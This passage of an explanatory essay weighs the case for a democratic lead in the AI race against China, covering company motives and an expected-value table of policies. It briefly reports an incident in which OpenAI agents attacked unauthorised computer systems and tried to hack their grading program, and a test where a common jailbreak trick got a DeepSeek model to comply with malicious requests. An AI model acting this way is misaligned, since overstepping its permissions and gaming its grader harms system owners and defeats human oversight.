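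Later events have supported some of his worries. Amodei's call to slow down followed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He acknowledged milder incidents at other companies, including his own, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He still believes people can build AI safely if they take enough time.

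Anthropic argues that American developers are at least more careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These differences are real, but they concern misuse by customers, so they are weaker evidence about whether a company can control a system smarter than its staff.

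### Company interests

Several of the people who warn about China stand to profit if governments believe them. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a vast project to build human-level AI and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. Transformer, which collected these cases, discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and has also financed think tanks that shaped American chip controls.

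Anthropic has interests of its own. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was proposing rules for the industry while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Chip controls and a ban on copying American models would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and export promotion would help Anthropic find customers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has accused the company of stoking fear to get regulations that would mainly burden developers of open models.

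However, some of what Anthropic supports would cost it money. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases of dangerous models, including his own company's, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model. Companies also draw different policies from the race story. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its chips around the world, while Anthropic argues that America wins by keeping them from China, and each position suits the interests of the company that holds it.

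The companies' argument can be correct even though they profit from it, but it makes sense to rely less on their word where other evidence exists. There is such evidence on whether China is racing at all. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for applying AI, mentions neither human-level AI nor superintelligence, and that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort would require. Aschenbrenner expected the CCP to recognise the stakes late and then move fast, so the present lack of a crash programme doesn't refute him. But it does strengthen Rendall and colleagues' worry that American talk of a race could provoke one.

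The strategy also faces an ethical objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If a few companies supply the governments with information about the rival, the systems for beating it and the safety rules for those systems, then citizens of the democracies have less control over the strategy than the word "democratic" suggests, and people in other countries have no control over it.

### If democracies hold back

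The advocates' strongest reply is that somebody will lead, and that rejecting their strategy may let a more repressive state do so. Amodei gave this again in November 2026 as a reason not to stop or pause. The argument is powerful against anyone who wants democracies to give up advanced AI on their own, but many critics want something else. Bauschard wants democracies strong enough to deter an attack, and Wright wants talks with China that lead towards international governance.

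Suppose, with invented numbers, that dominance by the democratic coalition is worth 0.5, a balance of power 0.6, dominance by a repressive state 0.1 and a catastrophe 0.

| Policy of the democracies | Coalition dominates | Balance of power | Repressive state dominates | Catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek a commanding lead | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0.36 |
| Keep pace to deter attack | 0% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.44 |
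| Stop | 0% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.19 |

Seeking a commanding lead is nearly twice as good as stopping but worse than keeping pace, so an advocate who compares it only with stopping leaves out the better option.

Amodei raises two objections to relying on a balance. First, if each generation of AI helps to build the next, a small lead grows by itself and may tip the balance towards whoever holds it. In the example, keeping pace is better than seeking the lead only while the chance that a repressive state dominates is below 36%. Second, he warns that a stable balance could resemble the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each power repressing its own people and none able to free the others. If that made a balance worth less than about 0.49, seeking the lead would again be better. Both objections have some force for an impartialist, who has to count the people inside the repressive bloc.

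But the same growth that could shift a balance of power towards China could also turn a modest American lead into permanent dominance, whatever American leaders intended. A value of 0.5 for the coalition's dominance already assumes that the coalition would govern fairly well abroad, remain democratic and share a good deal with others. If it did these things badly enough to lower the value to 0.25, seeking a commanding lead would be worth 0.185, slightly less than stopping.

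Some of the coalition's measures make sense under either policy. Protecting models from theft, for example, keeps a repressive state from taking the lead without giving anyone dominance. But chip controls strict enough to leave China two years behind do more than prevent defeat, so anyone who proposes them has to justify the dominance they might bring.
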